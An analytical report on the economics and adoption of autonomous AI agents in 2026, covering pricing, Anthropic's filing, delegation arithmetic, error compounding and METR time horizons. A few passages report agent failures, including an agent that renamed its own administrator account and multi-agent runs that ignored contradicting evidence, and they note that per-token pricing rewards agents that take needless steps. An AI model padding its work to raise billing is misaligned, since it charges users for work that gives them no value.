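Programmers are clearly giving agents more freedom to act without approval. By June 2026, before Anthropic changed the default, the share of Claude Code users with a rule that lets commands run without approval was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. The trend in how long agents work unattended is less certain, because only the longest turns grew and Anthropic's later study used different measures. More Codex users are running several tasks at once, which suggests that they are watching each task less closely. Outside programming, more people are using agents, but there is little evidence that they are giving each one more freedom.

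Programmers give agents a lot of autonomy over execution but little over planning. They let agents make most of the decisions about how to do a job and rarely block a command, but they still decide what the job is and reject many proposed plans. Agents probably have more autonomy than these figures suggest, because the Claude Code studies leave out sessions that run without a user present, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. This omission also means the studies provide almost no evidence about initiative, because in an interactive session a person has already started the work.

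## Does the growth reflect value to buyers or spending by sellers?

Agents gained users and revenue quickly in 2026, but growth can come from low prices as well as from products worth what they cost to run. Suppose an agent costs its maker $30 a month to run and sells for $20, and a customer values it at $22. The customer subscribes, and investors cover the $10 loss. At $30 the customer would leave. If most agents sold on these terms, their growth would show what sellers and investors favoured and reveal little about what buyers reward.

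### Flat rates, promotions and price cuts

A flat-rate plan costs the same each month regardless of use, up to a limit. In late 2026 Anthropic charged individuals $20 a month for Claude Pro and $100 or $200 for plans with larger allowances, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the investment-research firm Sacra. Developers who use the same models through the API pay by the token. For Opus 5.5, they pay $4 per million tokens they send and $20 per million the model writes.

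An agent session that sends 2 million tokens and gets back 100,000 would therefore cost a developer $10 at API prices. If a Pro subscriber's allowance covered ten such sessions a month, they would get $100 worth of work for $20. Another session within the allowance costs them nothing extra, so they might reasonably run one that is worth only a dollar to them. Counts of users and hours of agent work include that session, although the subscriber would not have paid $10 for it.

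This gap is a discount, but the seller doesn't necessarily lose money on it. API prices may include a large profit, and many subscribers use much less than their plan allows. GitHub is a clearer case of subsidy, because it acknowledged that it had absorbed much of the cost of long Copilot sessions until it began charging by use in the second quarter of 2026.

Promotions temporarily lower the price of extra use. OpenAI, for example, reset Codex usage limits in April 2026 and removed a five-hour cap that July. The best evidence of what a promotion was worth to customers comes after it ends. Large companies could use dots at no extra cost until 13 January 2027, so the value of dots to them was still unknown at the end of 2026.

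Permanent price cuts can also increase use. Anthropic estimated that its price cuts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Sacra. That is about 3% of what it would otherwise have earned in the third quarter, and revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Cuts that small can explain only a little of the growth unless customers were extremely sensitive to price.

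### What Anthropic's accounts show

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus an American company must publish before selling shares to the public. PYMNTS describes it as the first by a frontier AI laboratory. Companies are legally liable for false statements in a prospectus, so it is better evidence than a press release. An amendment on 2 November added third-quarter results, though Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the interim accounts are unaudited.

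According to the prospectus, revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The table combines figures from Rijo, Sacra, Daily Sabah and the newsletter thezvi, and the first-quarter operating result and compute shares are calculated from them. The operating result is revenue minus operating costs, and compute means spending on computing power and infrastructure.

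| | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($ billion) | 4.59 | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 |
| Operating result ($ billion) | −8.06 | −1.67 | 0.97 | −0.57 |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 159% | 72% | 48% | 58% |

Anthropic's net loss was far larger, at $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Most of it was an accounting charge, recorded because notes convertible into Anthropic's shares became more valuable. The charge has no bearing on whether customers paid enough for Claude.

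The compute figures, which cover both training new models and serving customers, are more useful. In 2025 Anthropic spent $1.59 on compute for every dollar of revenue, so investors were paying for much of it, although it is impossible to tell how much of that was training. By the second quarter of 2026, revenue was about twice the entire compute bill, so the compute needed to serve customers must have cost less, on average, than they paid.

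The third-quarter loss does little to change this. Anthropic attributed it mainly to $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs more than capacity booked years ahead, and to a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without the donation charge, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. A company renting extra computers at high prices also has less reason to give usage away, although some of the extra capacity may have gone to training.

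Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to thezvi, so it had used $9.4 billion of investors' money. Customers had bought about $21.3 billion of its products since the start of 2023. Investors had therefore covered roughly 30% of its spending, ignoring interest and unpaid bills.

A company can make a profit overall while subsidizing particular products. Suppose API customers pay $79 and subscribers pay $21, and each group's work costs $30 to provide. The company makes $40 overall but loses $9 on subscriptions. The costs in this example are invented, but the revenue split matches Sacra's report that 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from charges for use and 21% from subscriptions. Customers can use Claude Code either way, so it could be on the profitable side, the unprofitable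 side or both.

Other companies' accounts may also contain some of the subsidy. Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's largest shareholders and sell it computing power. If they charged Anthropic less than the market price, its results would look better than they should, though there is no evidence that they did. A subsidy could also come from Anthropic's customers, such as a start-up that uses venture capital to pay full price for tokens and resells the work below cost on a flat-rate plan. Anthropic would then record profitable revenue from use that the start-up's investors had paid for. Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue, but it did not name them, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*.

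The accounts also can't show whether Anthropic will keep covering its costs. The company has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. About $69.8 billion of that falls due in the year from the end of September, slightly more than the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares in November. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) adds that six chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, put in another $26 billion. These companies profit when AI use grows, even if users get little from it. With that much money, Anthropic could subsidise use heavily in 2027 if demand fell short of the capacity it has ordered.

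### Customers who came back and spent more

The number of customers who had spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the previous 12 months rose from more than 950 in September 2025 to more than 11,900 a year later. These customers provided 74% of its revenue. Companies that spend this much employ people to question large bills, so a flattering launch or a reset usage limit is unlikely to explain most of their purchases.

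Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from* explains that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier would now be spending about $900, after accounting for those who cut back or left. Total revenue over the preceding 12 months had grown about 13-fold. If the two figures cover the same customers and periods, earlier customers account for about 9/13, or 69%, of revenue, and new customers for the rest.

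Retention is especially informative here because most customers could have left. Muppidi and Hirsch report that many have no long-term contract and can reduce or cancel their spending at any time. Sacra reports that Anthropic has $13.8 billion in contracted future revenue, less than customers spent in the third quarter. Most of each quarter's revenue therefore comes from customers deciding to buy again.

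Run rates are weaker evidence because they magnify short bursts of use. Willison (2026) quotes a Reuters Breakingviews report that Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage charges by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription revenue. If a customer spends an extra $1 million on a single experiment in those four weeks, the run rate rises by $13 million, but actual revenue rises by only $1 million.

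But all these figures cover every Claude product, including a bank's agent that reconciles accounts, a lawyer's chat about a contract, and a program that calls Claude once to sort each incoming email. The prospectus reportedly gives no up-to-date revenue figure for Claude Code alone. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that more than half of the $100,000 customers used both the developer platform and one of Anthropic's own applications in the third quarter, up from about 30% in late 2025. These customers were therefore using more kinds of Claude product, but the applications include ordinary chat.

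Anthropic's accounts also don't show whether OpenAI covered the cost of serving the more than 35 million people who used its agents each week. Many of those users paid a flat subscription, and some paid nothing.

### More steps, more revenue

Even if customers pay the full cost, higher spending on agents may not mean that customers are getting more value from them. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* says customers are deploying more agents to complete more steps, which uses more tokens per task and increases Anthropic's revenue. When customers pay by the token, an agent that takes unnecessary steps to reach the same result earns its maker more money.

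The effect can be large because the software around the model sends back the whole record of the task at each step. Suppose every step adds 2,000 tokens to that record. Over n steps, the number of tokens sent is

2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1,000 × n × (n + 1)

An agent that fixes a bug in 10 steps sends 110,000 tokens, which cost 22 cents at $2 per million, the price of Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5. Another agent tries two wrong ideas first and needs 30 steps, so it sends 930,000 tokens, which cost $1.86. The customer gets the same repair for more than eight times the price. In practice the difference would be smaller, because Anthropic charges less for input it has already processed and agents condense long records.

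If customers gave each agent 500 jobs, the agent that needs 30 steps would have half the work and 89% of the revenue. Someone who measured market share by revenue and treated long runs as a sign of autonomy would conclude that the more autonomous product was winning easily. For the same reason, spending is a poor weight in the Price equation for products priced by the token.

The same problem affects Anthropic's retention figure. Cordle's *Token Bloat, Valuation Trap* cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that agents use 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as ordinary queries. A company that moved all its work from chat to agents could therefore spend nine times as much at constant token prices without doing any more work. Customers surely did more work as well, but the revenue figures alone cannot show how much.

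More steps can also be worth paying for. An agent that reruns every test before reporting success uses more tokens than one that stops at the first plausible answer, but it may save the customer hours. A customer who willingly pays $1.86 for a repair, without a subsidy, presumably expects it to be worth at least that much, but a rise from 22 cents to $1.86 doesn't show that the value rose too.

Counting finished tasks would avoid this problem. Flat-rate plans also avoid it, because extra steps raise the seller's costs but not its revenue. However, usage is harder to interpret under these plans because customers pay nothing for an additional session.

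### The backlash over AI bills

Customers noticed how much they were spending. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (June 2026) describes companies entering a phase of "sticker shock" and reports that Sam Altman called concern over AI costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". It also cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, which concluded that after they had invested in AI, "the value didn't arrive".

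According to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, some organisations had already reduced their use because of the cost. The output of GitHub's cloud agent fell after the company announced usage charges, which may be another example.

Other companies were investigating cheaper models and choosing more carefully which tokens to use for which tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). This is a form of capping, because a firm that reserves an expensive model for difficult jobs limits its bill while still using agents. It is unclear how many firms set a fixed ceiling on spending.

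Changing supplier was fairly easy. Companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out, according to Sacra. In the week to 18 August, OpenAI's low-priced GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens processed on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. Companies also switched for reasons other than cost. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

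Anthropic's revenue kept growing despite the backlash, by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, emphasises the slowdown. Revenue also rose by less in dollars, $5.4 billion in the third quarter compared with $6.8 billion in the second. Customers controlling their bills may have contributed, but thezvi attributes the slowdown mainly to a period in which Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals'. Anthropic still accounted for 60.1% of token spending among the businesses tracked by Ramp, a spending-management company, in the week to 11 October.

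Annual retention would be slow to show a drop in spending. If third-quarter revenue had fallen to half the second-quarter level, it would still have been about four times as high as a year earlier. The quarterly figures are a better test, and they show that customers as a whole spent more during the months when many were complaining about their bills.

### More code than finished software

Software is again the easiest place to check whether customers produced more as they paid more. He et al. reported in July 2026 that pull requests among 802 developers reached 2.09 times their baseline. But a team can double its pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller changes, or by making small repairs that were not worth a programmer's time before. Those repairs have some value, though probably less per pull request than the earlier work.

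In September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but raised releases, the versions that developers publish for others to use, by only 30%. They found no corresponding increase in downloads.

Amdahl's law, the rule behind Gwern's argument about human bottlenecks, offers one explanation. If coding becomes 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, releases speed up by 30% when coding originally took about 36% of the time:

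1 / (0.64 + 0.36/2.8) ≈ 1.30

The other 64% would be work such as deciding what to build, reviewing changes and testing. This is only an illustration, because 180% is the top of a range and more coding activity is not the same as faster coding. An agent may also write more code than the job needs. On Gwern's reasoning, though, such a bottleneck would increase the pressure to automate review too.

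Older experiments found much less benefit. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The tools have changed so much since then that the 19% is now mainly of historical interest. In February 2026 METR published early results from a follow-up, in which AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for developers from the first trial and 4% for new recruits. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. METR considered them unreliable and probably too low, because many developers withheld tasks from the study that they didn't want to do without AI.

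Firms' profits show even less change. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 37% of firms reported some effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as a year earlier, although the share of large firms scaling agents had risen from 27% to 40%. The question covers all AI, and it is yes-or-no, so a firm that saved $10,000 one year and $10 million the next would answer "yes" both times. Gains can also go to customers as lower prices, or to employees who finish early, without raising profits.

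### Can agents win without large productivity gains?

A purchase can make sense even if it has no measurable effect on profit. Suppose a programmer costs an employer $150,000 a year. The $200-a-month Claude plan costs $2,400 a year, so it pays for itself if it saves 1.6% of the programmer's time. The $20 plan needs to save only 0.16%, or about three hours of a 2,000-hour working year. No survey of company profits would detect gains that small, and METR's trials could not have detected them either. Heavy users who pay by the token need to gain much more, which may be why the complaints in 2026 were about usage bills.

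Customers may also keep buying a product that doesn't help them. METR's first volunteers thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down, so they would have renewed their subscriptions. Some people may prefer working with an agent because it takes over the dull parts, and some managers may buy agents because competitors have them. Market selection, as the claim defines it, requires only that more autonomous products gain use or revenue because of their autonomy. Continued purchases at a price that covers the seller's costs can be enough, even if productivity doesn't improve, as long as buyers are choosing the products for their autonomy.

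However, selection based on a mistaken belief is less likely to last. A firm sees the bill every month, while the benefit is spread over many employees and hard to measure. Once the firm compares the two, it may cut back, as some did in 2026. The developers who would not give up AI for METR's follow-up study suggest that the preference can survive long experience, but they were not deciding whether an employer should pay for the tokens.

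Gwern's example of high-frequency trading also involves competition among the buyers, since a firm that waits for human approval has to adopt agents or leave the market. This pressure depends on agents giving their users a real advantage. It was probably still weak in most industries in 2026, since 63% of the firms in McKinsey's survey reported no effect of any AI on their profits.

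## What explains which products succeeded?

Customers kept buying agents in 2026 while complaining about the bills, but some products failed. The table compares ten products on features that might explain why. Reversibility is how easily a user can undo a mistake. The ratings for unattended work, authority, verifiability and reversibility are judgements based on how each product works, not measurements.

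| Product | Unattended work | Authority to act | Verifiability | Reversibility | Distribution | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Mostly short | Broad, but asked first by default until August 2026 | High | High | Anthropic's plans and API | Grew very fast |
| Codex | Short to long | Broad within set folders | High | High | OpenAI's plans, then the main ChatGPT app | Grew very fast |
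| Devin | Long | Broad on its own cloud machine | High | High | Sales mainly to companies | Grew, with a small share of public code |
| Jules | Long | Broad on its own cloud machine | High | High | Google | Closed |
| Deep research (OpenAI) | Up to 30 minutes | None | Medium | High | ChatGPT menu, including free accounts | Kept; use unpublished |
| ChatGPT agent | Minutes | Wide, with approval for consequential actions | Low | Mixed | ChatGPT menu for paying users | Lost most weekly users; withdrawn |
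| Comet | Minutes | Wide, with few approvals | Low | Mixed | A separate browser | Still offered; retention unpublished |
| Manus | Long | Broad on its own cloud machine | Medium | Mixed | A start-up with no existing audience | Claimed over $100 million in annualised revenue |
| OpenClaw | Long; can start itself | As much as its owner allows | Varies | Low | Users install it themselves | Became popular; some firms banned it |
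| ChatGPT Work | Up to hours | User chooses | Medium | Mixed | The main ChatGPT app | Grew fast, counted together with Codex |

How autonomous these products were does not explain which ones succeeded. Devin and Jules both took a whole task and returned a finished change, but Google closed Jules while the business of Cognition, Devin's maker, grew. Claude Code outgrew both even though it asked for permission by default. Deep research had no authority to act, yet it outlasted ChatGPT agent, which had a lot. Buyers didn't always prefer less autonomy, though, since people made the effort to install OpenClaw, which could have access to almost everything on their computers.

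How easily a product's work can be checked and undone fits the outcomes somewhat better. Coding agents' mistakes are relatively easy to find and undo, and Jules was the only one of these agents to close. Its public output had grown about ninefold in the 13 months before it closed.

### When delegation pays

The earlier calculation for coding agents combined the time for briefing an agent with the time for checking its work. Separating them shows how much depends on checking. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes, briefing takes 5 and checking takes 10, and a failure again means doing the task by hand. With a success rate of p, delegating takes an average of

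5 + 10 + 60 × (1 − p) minutes

This is less than 60 minutes when p is above 15/60, or 25%. If checking takes 30 minutes instead of 10, the success rate has to exceed 35/60, or 58%. An automatic test that cut checking to one minute would lower the threshold to 10%, provided it caught every failure.

These thresholds make it easier to say when an agent is "considerably worse", the exception Gwern allows. An agent that fails seven times in ten can be worth using if its work is quick to check, while one that succeeds more than half the time can waste time if checking is slow.

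The calculation assumes that a failure only adds the time needed to redo the work. Suppose the agent succeeds 90% of the time and checking takes 10 minutes, so that delegating saves 39 minutes on average. If there is also a 2% chance that the agent does something irreversible, such as paying the wrong supplier, and sorting it out takes 40 hours, these errors add an average of 48 minutes per task. Delegating then loses 9 minutes per task, and it saves time only if the chance of an irreversible error is below about 1.6%.

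Checking the finished work wouldn't help, because the money would already be gone. But if the agent asked for approval before paying, and the user spent a minute checking the payment, delegation would save 38 minutes. So a customer can have good reason to let an agent work alone for hours and still insist on approving every payment, as OpenAI requires with dots.

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) gives a more general model, in which a worker chooses whether to delegate a task and how carefully to check the result. More careful checking costs more, and the worker redoes the task after finding an error. A small change in the AI's ability, or the worker's, can cause the worker to switch abruptly from doing the task by hand to delegating it, with or without checks. If all customers had the costs in the first example, raising an agent's success rate from 24% to 26% would turn them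 all from non-users into users. Customers' costs differ, so demand should rise less abruptly, but it could still rise much faster than the agent improves.

In this model, an error the worker misses doesn't add to the worker's time. An employee whose boss mainly rewards speed may therefore check too little and leave the employer with the damage.

Two other theoretical works link verification to the adoption of agents. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) proposes that firms will gain less from agents' ability to find and combine outside services when the results are expensive to verify. A firm may get a legal analysis in minutes and still need an expert to check whether the analysis is reliable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that chatbots and image generators succeeded early because people could easily judge their output. This explanation is convincing for image generators but less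 so for chatbots, whose factual errors can be hard to spot.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* also predicts that firms will use agents whose work they cannot afford to verify, because automation gets cheaper while expert checking gets more expensive. If so, high verification costs might not keep agents out of a market for long. Claude Code's users approve nearly every command and probably don't read all of them, which suggests that some people already skip the checking.

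### Do small errors add up?

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will get 20 independent steps right only about 36% of the time, the same result as in the earlier example of 50 steps at 98%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) works out how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to a given level, s. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and the agent never corrects a mistake, the number of steps is

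H = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has an even chance of completing a task of about 13 steps. At 99% accuracy, it has the same chance on a task of about 69 steps, and at 99.5%, about 138. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task the agent can complete at the same odds, so a new model that seems only slightly better on short questions may be much better as an agent.

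Coding agents can do better than this formula predicts because they can test their work as they go. Suppose an agent still makes a mistake in 5% of steps, but tests let it find and fix four fifths of those mistakes. Only 1% of steps then leave a lasting error, and the chance of completing 20 steps without one rises from 36% to 82%.

In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), Wan, Nourian and colleagues at the software company Postman tested something very close to the 20-step example. They gave 19 models jobs that involved calling online services, either as single tasks or in chains of up to 20. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single tasks and 72.7% of the longest chains, compared with the roughly 35% of chains it would have passed if its errors were independent.

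Part of this gap comes from the grading, since a chain could pass even if some intermediate steps were wrong. Wan and colleagues think the rest arises because a model that gets the early parts of a job right tends to get the later ones right too. In an extreme case, an agent might get every step right in 95 runs out of 100 and every step wrong in the other five. It would then be 95% accurate per step and still complete 95% of its 20-step jobs.

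When errors are correlated, long tasks succeed more often than they would if errors were independent, but the failures may be worse. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls the assumption that errors compound independently a useful starting point that experiments have not confirmed. It says runs tend to go either fine or catastrophically wrong, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which. If customers can't predict this either, they have to check every run.

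Inconsistency is another problem. Wan and colleagues ran each task five times. Every model passed between 85% and 92% of tasks at least once, but the share passed all five times ranged from 42% to 86% across models. A programmer can discard a failed attempt and try again, but consistency matters more when an agent sends emails or places orders, because trying again doesn't undo what it has already done.

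Agents also often fail to correct mistakes when they have the information to do so. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs by systems of several cooperating agents. In 72% of them, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. The study covers only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover. Another limitation is that an AI model, Claude, annotated the runs.

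Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own administrator account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would not have restored the account's name. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the failed runs.

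*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) explains how an early mistake can spread without any obvious contradiction. If an agent fails to filter a table, for example, the later calculations may all be consistent with one another and still be wrong. A good software test can catch such an error because it compares the result with something outside the agent's own reasoning, but browser agents usually lack such a test.

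### Occasional and dependable success

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how agents' success declines as tasks get longer. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs agents on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way.

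In February 2026, the organisation estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take people 14.5 hours about half the time, and tasks that take 63 minutes about 80% of the time. It made these estimates before correcting an error in its method in March. Even by the fairly weak standard of 80% success, the agent was therefore dependable only on tasks about one fourteenth as long as those it completed half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* argues that the 80% figure is more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without review.

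Even an 80% success rate may be too low, since skipping a half-hour review was worthwhile only above 90% in the earlier example. Extending the curve through the two estimates for Opus 4.6 gives a 90% horizon of, very roughly, 14 minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that, among tasks of about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly any harder for them. A small change in the required success rate could therefore change the estimated horizon a lot within that range.

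An agent that succeeds half the time overall may also be consistent on particular jobs. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, an agent using that model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A customer who learns which jobs an agent always gets right can delegate them long before it is reliable in general. Programmers who use an agent every day have many chances to learn this, whereas someone who tried ChatGPT agent on one dinner order might have concluded from a single failure that it couldn't do anything.

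The time horizons are an imperfect guide to what customers can delegate. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, unlike much paid work. The human timings come from people who are new to each project, and someone who already knows the project may work much faster. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about these timings hardly affected the estimate of how fast the horizons were growing. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

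Figures from inside AI companies are much lower than METR's. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that agents succeeded 80% of the time on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for unclear or impossible requests. On METR's tasks, Mythos Preview had the same success rate at four hours. Some of the difference must come from employees' familiarity with their own systems, since a job that takes an expert 16 minutes might take a newcomer two hours. Naam reports that people had expected this familiarity to explain a gap of up to ten times. He finds gaps of 33 and 41 times, but he compares the company figures with task lengths projected from a general index of AI capability, not with direct measurements. Customers might therefore have been right to supervise agents much more closely than METR's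 headline figures suggest.

### Could capability alone explain the pattern?

Better models could explain much of the table without any demand for autonomy. Customers may care only about good results and give an agent as much freedom as its reliability justifies. If so, Devin struggled in 2024 because its models were too weak for whole tasks, Cursor's customers moved from autocomplete to agents when the models improved, and GPT-5.6 let ChatGPT Work succeed where ChatGPT agent had failed. More autonomous products would then have gained users only because better models made both autonomy and success possible.

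Capability could also explain why coding agents succeeded before browser agents. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measure to other kinds of work, including computer use, and found similar exponential improvement but different horizons. A model could therefore be ready for long coding jobs while still unreliable in a browser. METR's first paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes longer horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, which customers also need before leaving an agent alone. Because success on long tasks is so sensitive to errors at each step, modest improvements could have produced the sudden growth of 2026.

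This account explains the timing well, but it explains less well which products succeeded at a given time. Cursor's customers could also use Anthropic's models, yet Cursor lost share among developers while Anthropic's own product, Claude Code, gained it, so access to a better model was evidently not enough. The remaining difference could come from price, reputation or the software around the model, which also affects how well an agent works. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and a stronger model might not fix all of these problems.

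Devin also continued to trail Claude Code after much better models became available to it, so adding autonomy to a capable model is probably not enough to make a product succeed.

The best-controlled comparison is between Claude Code users who approve each command and those who turn on auto-approve, because both can have the same model, subscription and kind of work. Many users let some commands run without asking. They already had the capability, so their choice is evidence that they wanted the benefits of skipping approval itself, such as fewer interruptions. But they had also already chosen Claude Code, so their settings do not show that they would have left for a rival that required more approvals.

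### Price, subsidy and distribution

Comparing options within one subscription helps separate the effect of autonomy from that of price. The more autonomous option became more popular in Cursor and less popular in ChatGPT. Each subscription cost the same whichever option people used, so a lower price cannot explain both results, though usage limits may have made one option more expensive to rely on than another.

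Price is much harder to separate from autonomy when different companies make the products. Devin and Claude Code had different prices, and their customers gave them different work. Still, the success of expensive models suggests that buyers did not choose on price alone. On the longest chains in Wan and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.5 beat an inexpensive DeepSeek model by only 3.6 percentage points, well within the margin of error, and cost about 22 times as much per attempt. Businesses with similar tasks therefore had a cheap alternative.

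An agent can also be cheap compared with an employee's time. This explanation overlaps with the autonomy explanation, because an agent saves that time partly by needing less supervision. A company that pays for an agent so its staff no longer have to spend an hour on a task is paying for autonomy as a way to reduce costs.

Product comparisons test the subsidy explanation least well, because companies don't publish what each product costs them to run. ChatGPT agent's decline shows that offering an agent at no extra charge was not enough for it to succeed. GitHub's move to usage charges allows a before-and-after comparison, but Copilot's revenue and its cloud agent's public output moved in opposite directions, and the cloud agent differs from the rest of Copilot in more than autonomy. No two products in the table are known to differ in subsidy but match in autonomy, capability and distribution.

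The products differed much more clearly in distribution, but wide distribution was neither necessary for an agent to attract customers nor sufficient to keep them. OpenClaw and Manus found users without an established app to promote them, while ChatGPT agent was in the menu of a hugely popular app and still lost its users. Google's Antigravity became much better known among developers in 2026, but the share of them using it did not grow.

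Distribution could still explain the size of the largest successes. ChatGPT Work had wider distribution than ChatGPT agent, but so much else had changed that comparing the two cannot separate the effect of distribution from the effects of autonomy or capability.

### Was easily checked work the deciding factor?

The fastest-growing products in the table are coding agents, whose work people can check relatively easily. Software also leads in Anthropic's API data, where no other field accounts for more than a few percent of agents' tool calls. But coding agents are overcounted, as described earlier, and programmers were also the first to build agents, so the data can't show that coding agents did better because their work is easier to check.

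The work of coding agents is about equally easy to verify, yet Claude Code, Devin and Jules had very different outcomes. Verifiability therefore can't explain which coding agents succeeded, and neither can autonomy.

Verifiability also affects capability, which limits what we can learn from comparing coding with browsing. The reinforcement learning that AI companies use to train models works best when software can score each attempt. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that this training has driven progress in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

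*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's November 2026 results. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its time-horizon measure. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

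Programmers may therefore have adopted agents early because they could check the work quickly, because the models were better at it, or both. The products in the table don't show which. A test would compare two kinds of work at which agents succeed equally often but which take people very different amounts of time to check. If customers delegated much more of the quickly checked work, verifiability would have an effect on adoption beyond its influence on training.

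AI products can succeed without automatic tests of their work. By June 2026, Codex's office user base was growing faster than its developer base, although a presentation has nothing like a software test. But people can look through a presentation before showing it to anyone, and keep a copy of the original. Deep research also survived, even though its citations were often wrong and tedious to check. Its mistakes do no harm until somebody relies on them. In the delegation arithmetic, customers can tolerate more errors if they can catch them before any damage or easily undo them afterwards. Reversibility may therefore partly make up for poor verifiability, though two product families are too few to establish how much.

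### What ten products can't show

With so few products, a feature can match the outcomes by luck. If coin tosses decided six yes-or-no features for each of the ten products, there would be about an even chance that at least one feature matched the outcomes, or their opposites, for eight or more products. Verifiability deserves to be taken more seriously than a random feature because it has a plausible mechanism, but its fit with the table is weak evidence.

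Rating the features after the outcomes are known makes this worse. Someone who knows that coding agents thrived may be more inclined to rate code as easy to check. People who had seen only a description of each product would give better ratings, but they might still disagree. The researchers who scored ten agents from the agents' code often disagreed about what actions each one could take.

The ten products are not independent either. OpenAI made four of them, so one change in its strategy or models can affect several outcomes. Agents from different companies may also use the same model. If a new Claude model improves both Claude Code and a competitor that uses the model, their growth is closer to one piece of evidence than two.

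Companies also choose which figures to publish. OpenAI usually reports weekly users, while Anthropic reports revenue and large customers. In a study of Claude Code, Anthropic reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the product. Readers can't reliably convert one of these figures into another, and a company can switch to a more flattering one when growth slows. Perplexity published a detailed study of what people did with Comet without reporting how many kept using it.

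There is even less evidence about products that failed. OpenAI never published usage figures for Atlas, and the only figures on ChatGPT agent's decline come from one unnamed person who spoke to The Information. Measurements of the underlying models have similar gaps. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available.

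Many small companies probably shut down their agents without press coverage. If 100 start-ups had sold highly autonomous agents and 98 had disappeared, a table of well-known products might include only the two survivors, and autonomy would seem to lead reliably to success. The same could be true of start-ups that sold closely supervised agents. Without a list of every agent launched, we can't know which kind failed more often.
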